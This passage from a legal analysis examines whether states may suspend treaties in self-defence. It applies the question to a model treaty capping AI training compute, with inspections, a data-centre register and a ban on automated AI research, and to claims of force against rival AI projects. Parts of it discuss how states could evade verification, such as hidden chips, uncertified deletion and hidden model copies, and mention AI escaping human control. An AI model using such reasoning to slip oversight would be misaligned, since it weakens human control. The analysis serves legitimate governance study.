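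The dates are also a problem, because parliament voted a day after the ceasefire, when Iran was arguably no longer exercising self-defence. Iran could say that it feared another attack, and that fear proved justified in February 2026, but a state preparing for a future attack is not yet defending itself against one. If a well-founded fear were enough, two hostile countries could suspend their inspection treaties permanently. On a strict view, Iran had a claim under Article 14 during the twelve-day war in June and again from 28 February, but not in the months between.

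That result is somewhat harsh, because the ceasefire gave Iran no assurance that the bombing was over, and information disclosed in September would still have been useful to an attacker in February. A tribunal might therefore allow a defender to keep a location secret for a time after the fighting stops. It would have to weigh this against the need for frequent inspections, since a state could turn uranium enriched to 60 per cent into bomb material in a few weeks. An eight-month gap defeats the purpose of the inspections for all the other parties to the NPT, nearly all of which are at peace with Iran.

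Iranian officials also said that the Agency had no procedure for inspecting bombed facilities, and unexploded munitions or contamination may well have made some halls too dangerous to enter. Impossibility could therefore excuse Iran temporarily, but it would not excuse a failure to report. Iran's demand for recognition of a right to enrich uranium has nothing to do with defence, so Article 14 could not justify a suspension of inspections that lasts until other states accept it.

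### How states invoke self-defence against treaties

Ukraine and Iran both used self-defence to explain their decisions to the public, then looked to the Vienna Convention for a legal ground. They may simply have been cautious. To plead self-defence, each would have had to show that the treaty prevented a particular defensive measure, and Iran would also have had to argue about who started the war. The Convention's rules on change of circumstances and material breach also set strict conditions, but every foreign ministry is familiar with them.

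Other governments have been even less explicit. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Britain stopped exchanging tax information with Russia, and the European Union partly suspended an agreement that made visas easier for Russians to obtain. Zrilič found that no state had invoked the law on the effects of war for measures of this kind. Since these states were not fighting Russia, they would have had trouble showing that the treaties hindered any defence of their own. Countermeasures are a more natural justification, though lawyers dispute whether states that are not directly injured may take them.

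A dissent in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923 offers older support for a broader right. Germany had refused passage through the Kiel Canal to a ship carrying weapons to Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's court, ruled against Germany. In their dissent, Judges Anzilotti and Huber wrote that a state may take extraordinary measures that temporarily affect a treaty for its national defence or neutrality, even if the treaty contains no such exception. The passage resembles Article 14, but it would give a state at peace more freedom than the ILC gave a victim of attack.

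No government appears to have cited Article 14 or Article 15 by name to justify suspending a treaty or to deny another state the right to do so. The nearest example for Article 15 is Zrilič's discussion of the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Shortly before the invasion, President Putin declared that they no longer existed. Zrilič suggests that Russia, as the aggressor, could not end them to its own benefit. A tribunal would first have to decide whether the agreements were treaties and whether Russia was a party, which Russia denied. The Security Council had also made no determination of aggression.

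The parties to the mine ban rejected Ukraine's suspension without deciding who the aggressor was or punishing Ukraine. Hollis had predicted this response in July 2025, expecting them to tolerate a breach and draw Ukraine back into discussion. But Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* alleges that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines. If so, the other parties have formally preserved the rule but have not stopped the conduct it forbids.

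## What suspension would do to limits on AI development

A limit on AI development would be harder to restore after a suspension than one on mines or uranium. Ukraine can clear its mines after the war, and inspectors may yet account for Iran's uranium. But if two states stopped observing a cap on AI training for six months, the models they trained in that time would still exist when the cap came back into operation.

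### The model treaty

The model treaty is invented and no government has proposed it, but most of its parts come from research published in 2025 and 2026.

The fullest source on limits to AI development is a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require permission for runs above 10^22. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and the total used in training is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar scheme in which states also track chip production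 and restrict research that would make the cap less effective. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end.

The model treaty has four parties. A and B are rivals with large AI industries, C is A's ally and has a smaller one, and D stays out of other countries' wars. They have agreed on five rules:

- No party may train a model with more than 10^27 operations, or let anyone on its territory do so. Any later training of the same model counts towards the total.
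- Each party keeps a register of its AI data centres, with their locations and the number and type of their chips, and updates it every 90 days.
- Inspectors from any party may visit registered sites and places where they suspect an unregistered one.
- No party may let AI systems carry out research on how to build more capable AI systems.
- A party may withdraw on six months' notice.

Scher and colleagues set the draft's cap slightly below the scale of leading models in August 2025. The model treaty's cap is a thousand times higher, which governments whose companies already train large models would find easier to accept. The treaty's register and its 90-day updates come from the draft. The draft would also ban much research by people, while the model treaty bans only automated research. Scher and colleagues fear that automated research could find better methods quickly enough to make up for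 limits on hardware.

START, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms, had the same six-month notice period. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, based partly on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

The treaty does not mention war, suspension or courts, so the general law has to supply the answers.

### Before anyone pleads self-defence

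Suppose soldiers from A and B exchange fire across their border and forty of them die. Under Article 3 of the 2011 articles, the treaty continues. Article 4 doesn't apply, because the treaty has no clause on war.

Under Article 5, whether a treaty can be suspended in an armed conflict depends on interpreting its text. As Finke notes, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a withdrawing state bound for as long as it is at war. The parties to the model treaty did not copy that rule, which B's lawyers might take as a sign that they wanted freedom in wartime. But the parties also wanted six months' warning before one of them trained AI without limit. A notice of suspension takes effect when it arrives, so suspension on the day of a clash would deprive them of that warning.

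The preamble could settle the point. Scher and colleagues open their preamble with alarm at the prospect that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone. If the model treaty had a similar preamble, it would be hard to argue that the parties meant to drop the cap whenever two of them exchanged fire.

Under Article 6, the small scale of the clash favours keeping the treaty. D's neutrality does too, although D is only one state, and its interests count for less than those of fifty neutral states would in a larger treaty. If the clash grew into a long war with C on A's side, three of the four parties would be fighting, and the factors would weigh against keeping the treaty.

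The list referred to in Article 7 supports this treaty less than it would support a simple cap. Under the International Law Commission's definition, a law-making treaty does not set up a system, and a register with inspectors looks like one. The treaty doesn't fit the category of permanent regimes either, since any party can leave in six months. Article 6 is therefore the only basis for the treaty surviving the border clash.

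Neither A nor B has a good argument for suspension under these rules while the fighting is small. To stop performing the treaty immediately, each has to claim self-defence.

### Testing each provision

The table shows when a state with a sound claim of self-defence could suspend each part of the model treaty.

| Provision | Impossibility reading | Blocked-measure reading | Disadvantage reading |
|---|---|---|---|
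| Inspections near the front | Only if the visits make resistance hopeless | Where inspectors would see troops or air defences | Almost always |
| Inspections elsewhere | Almost never | For enemy inspectors, and at military sites | Almost always |
| Register of data centres | Only if exposure makes resistance hopeless | For new locations and military sites, but not for totals | Almost always |
| Cap of 10^27 operations | Almost never | If no permitted model can do a necessary job and a larger one would be ready in time | Almost always |
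| Ban on automated AI research | Almost never | Almost never | Almost always |
| Six months' notice of withdrawal | Never | Never | Arguably |

Suspension is easiest to justify for inspections near the front. An inspector who drives to a data centre ten kilometres behind the lines will pass artillery and supply columns. Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but A has probably closed its airspace.

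Even far from the front, A can hardly admit officials from B. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's data centres, and medium-sized training runs could not start without written approval from both. In a war between those two countries, each would have enemy officials in its data centres who could veto some of its training runs. But A could keep admitting D's inspectors to civilian sites, unless it had good reason to think that D would pass information to B.

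The register is nearly as easy to suspend, because a list of data centres and their chips could serve as a list of targets. But the benefit to A would be limited, because B already has the last update, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. A could still hide smaller sites and chips it moves after the fighting starts. For those, it could suspend the duty to give locations and continue to report how many chips it has. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 14 days' notice before a state moves chips, but lets it move them in an emergency and report the transfer as soon as practicable. A rule like that would give a state less reason to suspend the register.

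A defender that has lawfully suspended the cap has no reason to suspend the withdrawal clause as well. It already has the relief it needs, and Article 14 gives it no right to withdraw from the treaty permanently.

### Whether a defender needs a bigger model

Armies already use the most capable AI models. According to *Инструмент не для всех* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, the American military and intelligence services used AI to plan and carry out attacks on Venezuela and Iran. Media reports identified the model as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Kommersant describes a system that can compare satellite images, drone footage, hacked cameras and intercepted messages in real time, simulate battles, and identify and rank targets. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026), an opinion article in The Indian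 Express, adds that Washington and Beijing would presumably both value AI that finds software vulnerabilities or strengthens their cyber operations.

If a model can do all this, a better one might find missile launchers sooner or repair flaws in air defence software before the enemy exploits them. A could then argue that the cap keeps it from making the tool it needs to stop the attack, which is a much stronger argument than a general wish to keep up with B.

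But the cap limits training, not use, and the reported operations relied on an existing model. A may use every model it already has and train new ones with up to 10^27 computing operations. Finke points out that such a cap does not stop AI from improving, because developers also find better data and algorithms. On the blocked-measure reading, A has to name a defensive task that no permitted model can do and show that a larger model could do it.

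The second half of that proof may be impossible to provide. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict, before a new AI is trained, what it will be able to do, which is why they limit computing power instead of capabilities. Suppose A's permitted models find half the flaws in its radar software. A model trained with three times the computing power might find nearly all of them or only a few more, and A cannot know which until it has exceeded the cap. B could not prove that the larger model would fail, either. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ put the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence, so A would probably lose the argument in court.

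Timing helps A's case more than it would help a state that wanted to build submarines, because a new model might reach A's army within a few months, and a war can easily last that long. A claim that is speculative in the first week could be plausible after six months of fighting, especially if A has by then found specific tasks at which its existing models fail. This is a problem for the cap, because the state with the most chips can train fastest and so has the best argument that a larger model would arrive in time.

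On the blocked-measure reading, suspending the ban on automated AI research is much harder to justify. Research leads to a better method, which leads to a better model, which may lead to a better weapon. A would have to show that it could complete this whole chain during the war, and that its own scientists could not do the work. If A only wants to adapt a drone's software to new camouflage, the ban probably doesn't prevent that. Scher and colleagues' draft exempts work on specific applications that does not advance general capabilities, and the model treaty's ban has much the same scope.

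Under the disadvantage reading, both the cap and the research ban are suspended as soon as the fighting starts. Under the blocked-measure reading, they usually stay in force for the first weeks, but most inspections and much of the register are suspended in that time. A and B would then each have to take the other's word that it was still observing the cap.

### Twenty-nine days

A cap is useful in a crisis only if someone can decide, before a state has trained its model, whether that state may ignore the cap. A million chips, each performing about 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 29 days. A tenth as many chips would take about 290 days.

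The figure of 4 x 10^14 operations a second per chip is cautious. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, so the figure is about 40 per cent of its rated speed. Chips in a large training run fall short of their rating because they spend time waiting for data from one another. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent and a coarser 8-bit format, in which an H100 works twice as fast. On those assumptions, a million H100s would reach the cap in about 12 days. Nvidia's later B200 is about two and a half times as fast as the H100, so at 40 per cent of their rating a million B200s would also take about 12 days.

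These times cover only the computing. Engineers also need time to prepare the data and code beforehand, and to test the model and adapt it to military work afterwards. In 2025, Scher and colleagues classed sites with more than 100,000 H100s among the very largest, so to use a million chips a state would have to connect several such sites or build bigger ones.

Suppose A and B each have a million chips and C has 100,000. Fighting starts on 1 March, and all three stop observing the treaty.

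| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Soldiers clash at the border. A and B each report to the Security Council that they are acting in self-defence. |
| 3 March | A and B each notify the other parties that they are suspending the whole treaty. |
| 8 March | C joins the war at A's request, claims collective self-defence and suspends the whole treaty too. |
| 10 March | The last inspectors leave. A, B and C each start a training run on all their chips. |
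| Late March | A court as fast as the ICJ was in Ukraine's case in 2022 could issue an interim order, if it had jurisdiction. |
| 8 April | The runs in A and B pass 10^27 operations. |
| 5 June | The same runs pass 3 x 10^27 operations. |
| 3 September | A notice of withdrawal sent on 3 March would have taken effect. |
| Late December | C's run reaches 10^27 operations. |
| Two years later | A court as fast as the ICJ was in the *Nicaragua* case could give judgment. |

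The Security Council and the General Assembly have both found aggression within a week of an attack, which would be soon enough. But if A or B is a permanent member of the Council, it can veto a finding against itself, and the Assembly might not condemn anyone over a border clash with forty dead. If a court took two years to give judgment, A could complete about 25 such runs in that time, one after another. A court could act within 29 days only by making an interim order, and the model treaty gives no court jurisdiction to make one.

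Neither A nor B exceeds the cap before 8 April, so until then neither has breached it, even if its suspension was invalid. A run that has used 9 x 10^26 operations is lawful under the treaty. If a ceasefire came on 21 March and both states stopped their runs, the only breaches would be of the rules on inspections and the register. Mediators therefore have a few weeks to save the cap without deciding who attacked.

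A state that prepared for the crisis would leave them less time. If A already had a model trained with 9 x 10^26 operations, it could resume training and pass the cap in about three days. The treaty allows A to keep such a model ready, and from the outside this looks the same as ordinary commercial development.

C has the weakest case for suspending the cap. It may suspend only what hinders its own part in the defence, and if it has sent two squadrons of fighters, a limit on AI training does not hinder them. C's training run would not reach the cap until December, so C could hardly claim in March that the cap was hindering its defence. Its notice of suspension would mainly give B a reason to believe that the whole alliance was racing.

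### What resumption does not restore

Suppose the war ends in September and the treaty resumes. From then on the parties may not start new runs above 10^27, but the treaty does not forbid owning or using the models they trained in the meantime. If A's suspension was valid, A trained its model lawfully and may keep it.

If B's suspension was invalid, B breached the cap and owes reparation. Under the law of state responsibility, reparation could include restoring the earlier position as far as possible, so a tribunal might order B to delete its model. Inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed, but they cannot confirm that B has deleted every copy of a model, because its files fit on a few hard drives. Before deleting the model, B could also use it to generate training data for smaller models that comply with the cap.

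Engineers would also keep what they learned during the suspension. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. Some of that progress would continue under the model treaty, because people may still do some research. If suspending the research ban doubled the pace, the computing needed would fall to a ninth in a year instead of a third. A run of 10^27 operations would then produce what had taken 9 x 10^27 a year earlier. When the treaty resumed, a cap of 10^27 would allow a much more capable model than before, and the parties would have to lower it to about 3 x 10^26 to get back to where an ordinary year would have left them. A single discovery can have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by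 a factor of about seven.

The treaty might also fail to cover what needs controlling. According to *The Closing Window*, once someone has created a catastrophically dangerous system, governments have to monitor the running of AI models as well as their training. They could look for forbidden work, such as the development of biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. The model treaty has no rules for such monitoring. If A's wartime model turned out to be that dangerous, the parties would need to negotiate a new agreement just after a war.

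Suspension would leave a six-month gap in the inspection record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, distinguishes finding a state's AI chips from checking what known chips are doing. After a war, inspectors would have to find the chips again. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for the original inventory, and a second could take at least as long if the states had scattered their chips. Some chips would be missing, and their owners would say that bombs had destroyed them. It would therefore be wise to copy the draft's rule that a chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, although that would be unfair to a state whose data centre really had burned down.

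Checking what the chips did during the war is harder still. Inspectors could ask for records of past work and rerun samples to see whether they match, but a state with something to hide would not have kept honest records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare data centres with their designs to check for hidden rooms, and use satellite and infrared images to find secret sites. Satellites would keep working during a suspension, which would fill part of the gap, but they are less useful for detecting training spread over many small sites.

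A suspension can last until the treaty expires, as it did with New START, the last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations, and had not resumed it when the treaty expired.

### Whether D stays bound alone

By mid-March, three of the four parties claim to have suspended the treaty. D has not attacked anyone and has no claim of self-defence. Whether it must still observe the cap depends on whose suspension was valid, which nobody has decided.

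Suppose that A was the victim and that its suspension of the cap was valid towards every party. Suspension releases both sides, so A and D no longer owe each other the cap. The same applies to C and D if C's suspension was valid. But if B committed aggression, it may not suspend the treaty to its own benefit. Even without a finding by the Council, B has a poor case under Article 6 for dropping a promise to a neutral state because of a border clash. B and D therefore still owe each other the cap.

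D would then be bound only to the aggressor. Because D cannot exceed a cap towards some states while observing it towards others, this single duty would keep it below 10^27. If all three suspensions were invalid, D and every other party would be bound to each other.

D has several ways out of the treaty. By turning away D's inspectors, B has probably committed a material breach, since the treaty cannot work without inspections. D could then suspend the treaty if the breach had radically changed every party's position. It would not have to prove that B had exceeded the cap, which it could hardly do without inspectors. D could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke finds it hard to predict what would count, but says one likely case is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Three members training without limit would be at least as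 serious for D. To avoid a legal argument, D could give six months' notice and be out of the treaty in September.

Whether D would want to leave depends on how many chips it has. If it has few, the cap does not constrain it, and it gains more by insisting that the others are still bound. If it has 100,000, it would need 290 days to reach the cap and would fall further behind every month. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a gap of that size gives a country in second or third place a reason to use any freedom it gets. If there were fifty neutral parties instead of one, the cap would at least continue among the fifty, whatever A, B and C did.

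### Why the treaty might hold

All of this assumes that A and B suspend everything they can and start training at once, which governments do not always do. When Russia suspended New START, it stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. A and B could likewise keep to the cap, and Article 14 requires something close to that. The weakness is that each side would be relying on the other's word, though the arrangement would be less fragile with D's inspectors still at work.

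Many wars are also too short for suspension to matter. Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025, and the Iran-Israel war in June lasted twelve days. A state with a million H100s could not have reached the cap at the slower rate during either war. The right to suspend under Article 14 ends when the fighting does, and a training run in progress then has to stop below the limit. A government that had already spent heavily on the run might look for reasons to say that the war was continuing.

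The side with fewer chips has a good reason to keep the cap. If A has 100,000 chips and B has a million, suspending the cap between them would let B train a larger model in a month, while A would need most of a year to do the same. A would do better to suspend only the inspections that endanger its troops. But the cap survives this way only if the decision is A's. B could send its own notice suspending the cap, and A would then have to insist that the notice was invalid while watching B's data centres from space.

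The most hopeful argument is that the parties might keep to the limits even after suspension because they fear the technology more than each other. States that had signed a treaty like this would presumably believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that an uncontrolled AI could kill their own people along with the enemy's. A government with that belief would see nothing to gain from training a dangerous model first. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all held poison gas, and none used it on the others' armies in battle, though fear of retaliation explains much of that.

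The comparison supports the pessimists in one respect, because an army knows within hours that its enemy has used gas, but A might not learn for months that B had trained a larger model. If A feared B's AI more than AI in general, not knowing whether B had done so would push A to train one too.

Today's governments do not seem to fear AI enough. The Indian Express article describes a collective action problem, in which each country refuses to restrain itself because of the other, and predicts cooperation on incidents and safety standards rather than limits. The November agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi covers military decisions, not development, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. But governments with so little fear of AI would not have signed the model treaty, so the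 attitude of today's governments is only a rough guide to how A and B would behave.

If A and B did want to save the cap, they could agree to do so during the war, because under Article 8 of the 2011 articles enemies can make treaties with each other, including agreements that change an existing treaty. The International Law Commission quotes the British jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, who observed that belligerents may have to conclude such agreements through a neutral state but that the agreements are binding once made. A and B could exchange letters through D, promising to stay below 10^27 until the fighting ends, and neither would have to admit that the other was acting in self-defence.

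## Self-defence claimed against another state's AI development

The border clash between soldiers from A and B had nothing to do with AI, but a treaty that limits AI development could also cause a war. A might learn that B is training a model far above the cap, decide that the model would leave A at B's mercy, bomb B's data centres and report to the Security Council that it acted in self-defence.

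A's claim depends on four premises:

- B's model would threaten A's survival.
- The threat is imminent, or A's last chance to stop it is passing.
- Nothing short of force would stop B.
- The force is proportionate to the threat.

No state appears to have attacked another on this ground, but several proposals assume that states would.

### Proposals that assume sabotage or force

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any state's bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They deny advocating attacks and argue in terms of deterrence, in which each state holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage its project.

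TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in favour of MAIM, argues that the United States should make clear that a rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation". That wording is legally awkward because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat of force as well as its use, and the ICJ advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Retaliation also differs from self-defence, which must repel an attack.

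Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come closer to a legal argument. Iskander Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and its bid "can be considered an act of war". They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt. That amounts to a prediction about how the law will change. The UN Charter does not use the phrase "act of war", and Article 51 requires an armed attack for self-defence.

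Other critics worry that a state with poor intelligence might strike too early, or that a sudden breakthrough might catch it off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers and that MAIM reduces them through agreed warnings, transparency and inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, but that this would be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would rely on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

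The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would itself permit the use of force. Article XII cites Article 51 of the Charter and adds that self-defence against superintelligence "may require pre-emptive actions". A party may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor is breaking the limits in order to develop superintelligence, or is about to. The target need not have joined the treaty. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

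Except in emergencies, the draft requires a party to first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The party must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not take territory or change a regime. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate and agree that an action meeting these requirements is not "an act of aggression".

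Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to be explicit because clear threats deter better and written conditions may prevent abuse. The precedents they cite include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that states take such measures but don't establish that the law allows them. Only the sanctions clearly had the Security Council's authority.

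### A threat to survival without an armed attack

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence, and "completely dominate its rivals". Even if they are right, a state does not commit an attack merely by gaining the capacity for one. The United States made a milder version of this argument in *Nicaragua*, citing Nicaragua's military build-up as proof of aggressive intent. The ICJ called the point irrelevant because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted.

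A would stress that B, unlike a state that has accepted no such limit, agreed in the model treaty to limit the size of its training runs. B can therefore no longer say that their size is its own business. But a breach of the treaty is not an armed attack merely because the treaty's subject is dangerous. The ordinary responses to a breach are suspension, compensation and countermeasures, and under the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures may not involve force.

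The motive for a strike matters too. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* asks whether the prospect of human-level AI could tempt states into war, to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. Only the second motive resembles defence. If A bombed B's data centres and then trained its own model above the cap, its claim to have acted for its survival would look like a pretext.

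The danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues is a system that escapes human control and kills people everywhere, including in B. The law of self-defence fits this danger even less well, because B would be a victim and not an attacker. A could call B reckless and might plead necessity, the excuse for breaking a rule to avert a grave peril. But under the 2001 articles necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside even by agreement. The ban on aggression is the standard example. A's plea would therefore depend on the view, held by some lawyers, that a very limited strike falls outside that ban.

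In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), the law professor Asaf Lubin calls the rules on force "myopic" because they address the start and conduct of wars and neglect the preparations states make in peacetime, including the development of military AI. His criticism is a reason to negotiate limits, but it gives A no right to enforce them by bombing.

### Imminence and the last chance

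The standard for using force in self-defence before an attack comes from an incident in 1837. British troops crossed the Niagara river from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

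Lawyers disagree about whether this standard survived the Charter. Some read Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", as ruling out any earlier action. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The ICJ avoided the question in both *Nicaragua* and *Congo v. Uganda*. Far fewer accept preventive self-defence, the use of force against a danger that may arise later. In 2002 the United States claimed a right to act even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Two years later a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted action against imminent attacks but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council. It reasoned that allowing one state to strike preventively would allow all of them to.

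In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen applied these rules to the competition between the United States and China. They concluded that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, so self-defence was not available. They were writing in 2024 about research in general, and a single training run intended for war might be a harder case.

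A's best argument relies on a looser version of imminence, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself. In 2017 Britain's attorney general endorsed a list of factors for judging imminence, including whether other chances to act were likely. This argument has force for AI because A can bomb a training run in progress, but once the model exists B can hide copies of it, and A could not be sure that a later strike would destroy them all. However, the last-window test in its usual form also requires that the adversary has committed itself to attacking. A would have to prove what B's leaders meant to do with the model, and they may not have decided.

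The timing is just as hard to prove. Hendrycks and Khoja focus on the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people, and say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has argued that the process could take days to weeks. A has time for diplomacy and the Security Council if it takes years, but no time to collect the evidence that would justify a strike if it takes days.

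Exceeding the cap on computing would by itself be weak evidence of an imminent attack, because negotiators set a cap with a safety margin. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as their draft treaty allows. A state that trained a similar model under that treaty would breach it, but it would be hard to call the model an imminent attack.

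### Other means and proportionate force

A may use force only if nothing else would work. Corn and Jensen studied one alternative, poisoning a rival's training data. They think this would probably not count as force, so the saboteur would not need to claim self-defence. It might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. B's treaty promise helps A here, since B is no longer free to exceed the cap. A could also defend the sabotage as a countermeasure against B's breach.

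These options weaken the case for bombing as long as they might succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, which would leave ballistic attacks as the only credible threat and make deterrence dangerously unstable. A could then more easily show that it had no alternative to bombing. For a similar reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects. B would say that protecting a data centre from hackers is an ordinary precaution.

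Proportionality limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. If force were weighed against human extinction, almost any amount would be proportionate, including an invasion. The draft treaty guards against this by restricting action to the AI project. A narrow strike may be feasible because frontier data centres are large and hot, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they would be difficult to put underground.

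But even if A has a good claim of self-defence, it must obey the rules on targets. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless it can conclude that the facility makes an effective contribution to military action or is intended for such use. A centre that trains a general-purpose model may contribute nothing to B's armed forces until the training ends, so A would have to rely on the centre's intended use. If the centre also runs hospital records or banking, A must weigh the harm to the people who depend on them and look for more discriminating means of attack. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether staff at a data centre with both civilian and military uses could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

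According to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026), Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day before. Because the Iranian strikes took place during a war, they offer little guidance on whether a state may start one to stop a training run. The word "legitimate" in the title does not settle whether the strikes were lawful.

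### Osirak and the 2025 strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council that the reactor would have produced bombs for use against Israel and that diplomacy had failed. It also said the reactor would soon have started up, and that bombing it after that would have spread radiation over Baghdad. This argument, that Israel had to act before it was too late, is much like the one about copies of a model.

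No member of the Security Council accepted Israel's claim of self-defence. On 19 June, in resolution 487, all fifteen condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The British ambassador used the language of the *Caroline*, saying there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The American ambassador gave a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open the possibility of a lawful strike in another case. The Council did not call the raid aggression, but the General Assembly did in November.

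The resolution also recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, and Iraq had accepted international inspections. The comparison with the AI case is not exact, because there the treaty would forbid what B was building. Osirak also does little to support the claim that only force works. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme.

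In June 2025 Israel made a similar case for attacking Iran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, or perhaps a few months, and Israel presented the attack as its last opportunity to stop it. Grossi, of the IAEA, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued that Israel's claim failed even on a generous view of anticipatory self-defence, because he saw no good evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon.

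Israel's lawyers also argued that Israel and Iran were already at war, because Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and supported armed groups that were fighting it, and therefore that Israel did not need a new right of self-defence in June 2025. The Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany developed this argument. Critics replied that Iran's last direct attack had been eight months earlier. A could argue that it was already at war with B only if the two had been fighting before.

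The political response differed greatly from that of 1981. The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the strikes. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS states, including China, Russia and India, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law. This response is weak evidence that the rule is loosening, because the G7 statement did not endorse preventive force, though some lawyers may give it more weight. After the larger American campaign of 2026, the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argued that neither of the Charter's two exceptions applied, since the Security Council had not authorized the campaign and the United States was not responding to an armed attack.

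A self-defence claim against AI development would rest on weaker evidence than either nuclear case. Inspectors had weighed Iran's enriched uranium, and physicists know how much a bomb requires, but nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system. B's model would also have many peaceful uses.

### Who may suspend after a strike

After bombing B's data centres, A cites its right of self-defence and suspends the register and the inspections towards B. B reports an armed attack, calls A the aggressor and suspends the same provisions. Which state may suspend them depends on whether B's training run amounted to an armed attack, or to an imminent one that A was allowed to forestall.

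| | The run was an actual or imminent armed attack | The run was only a breach of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
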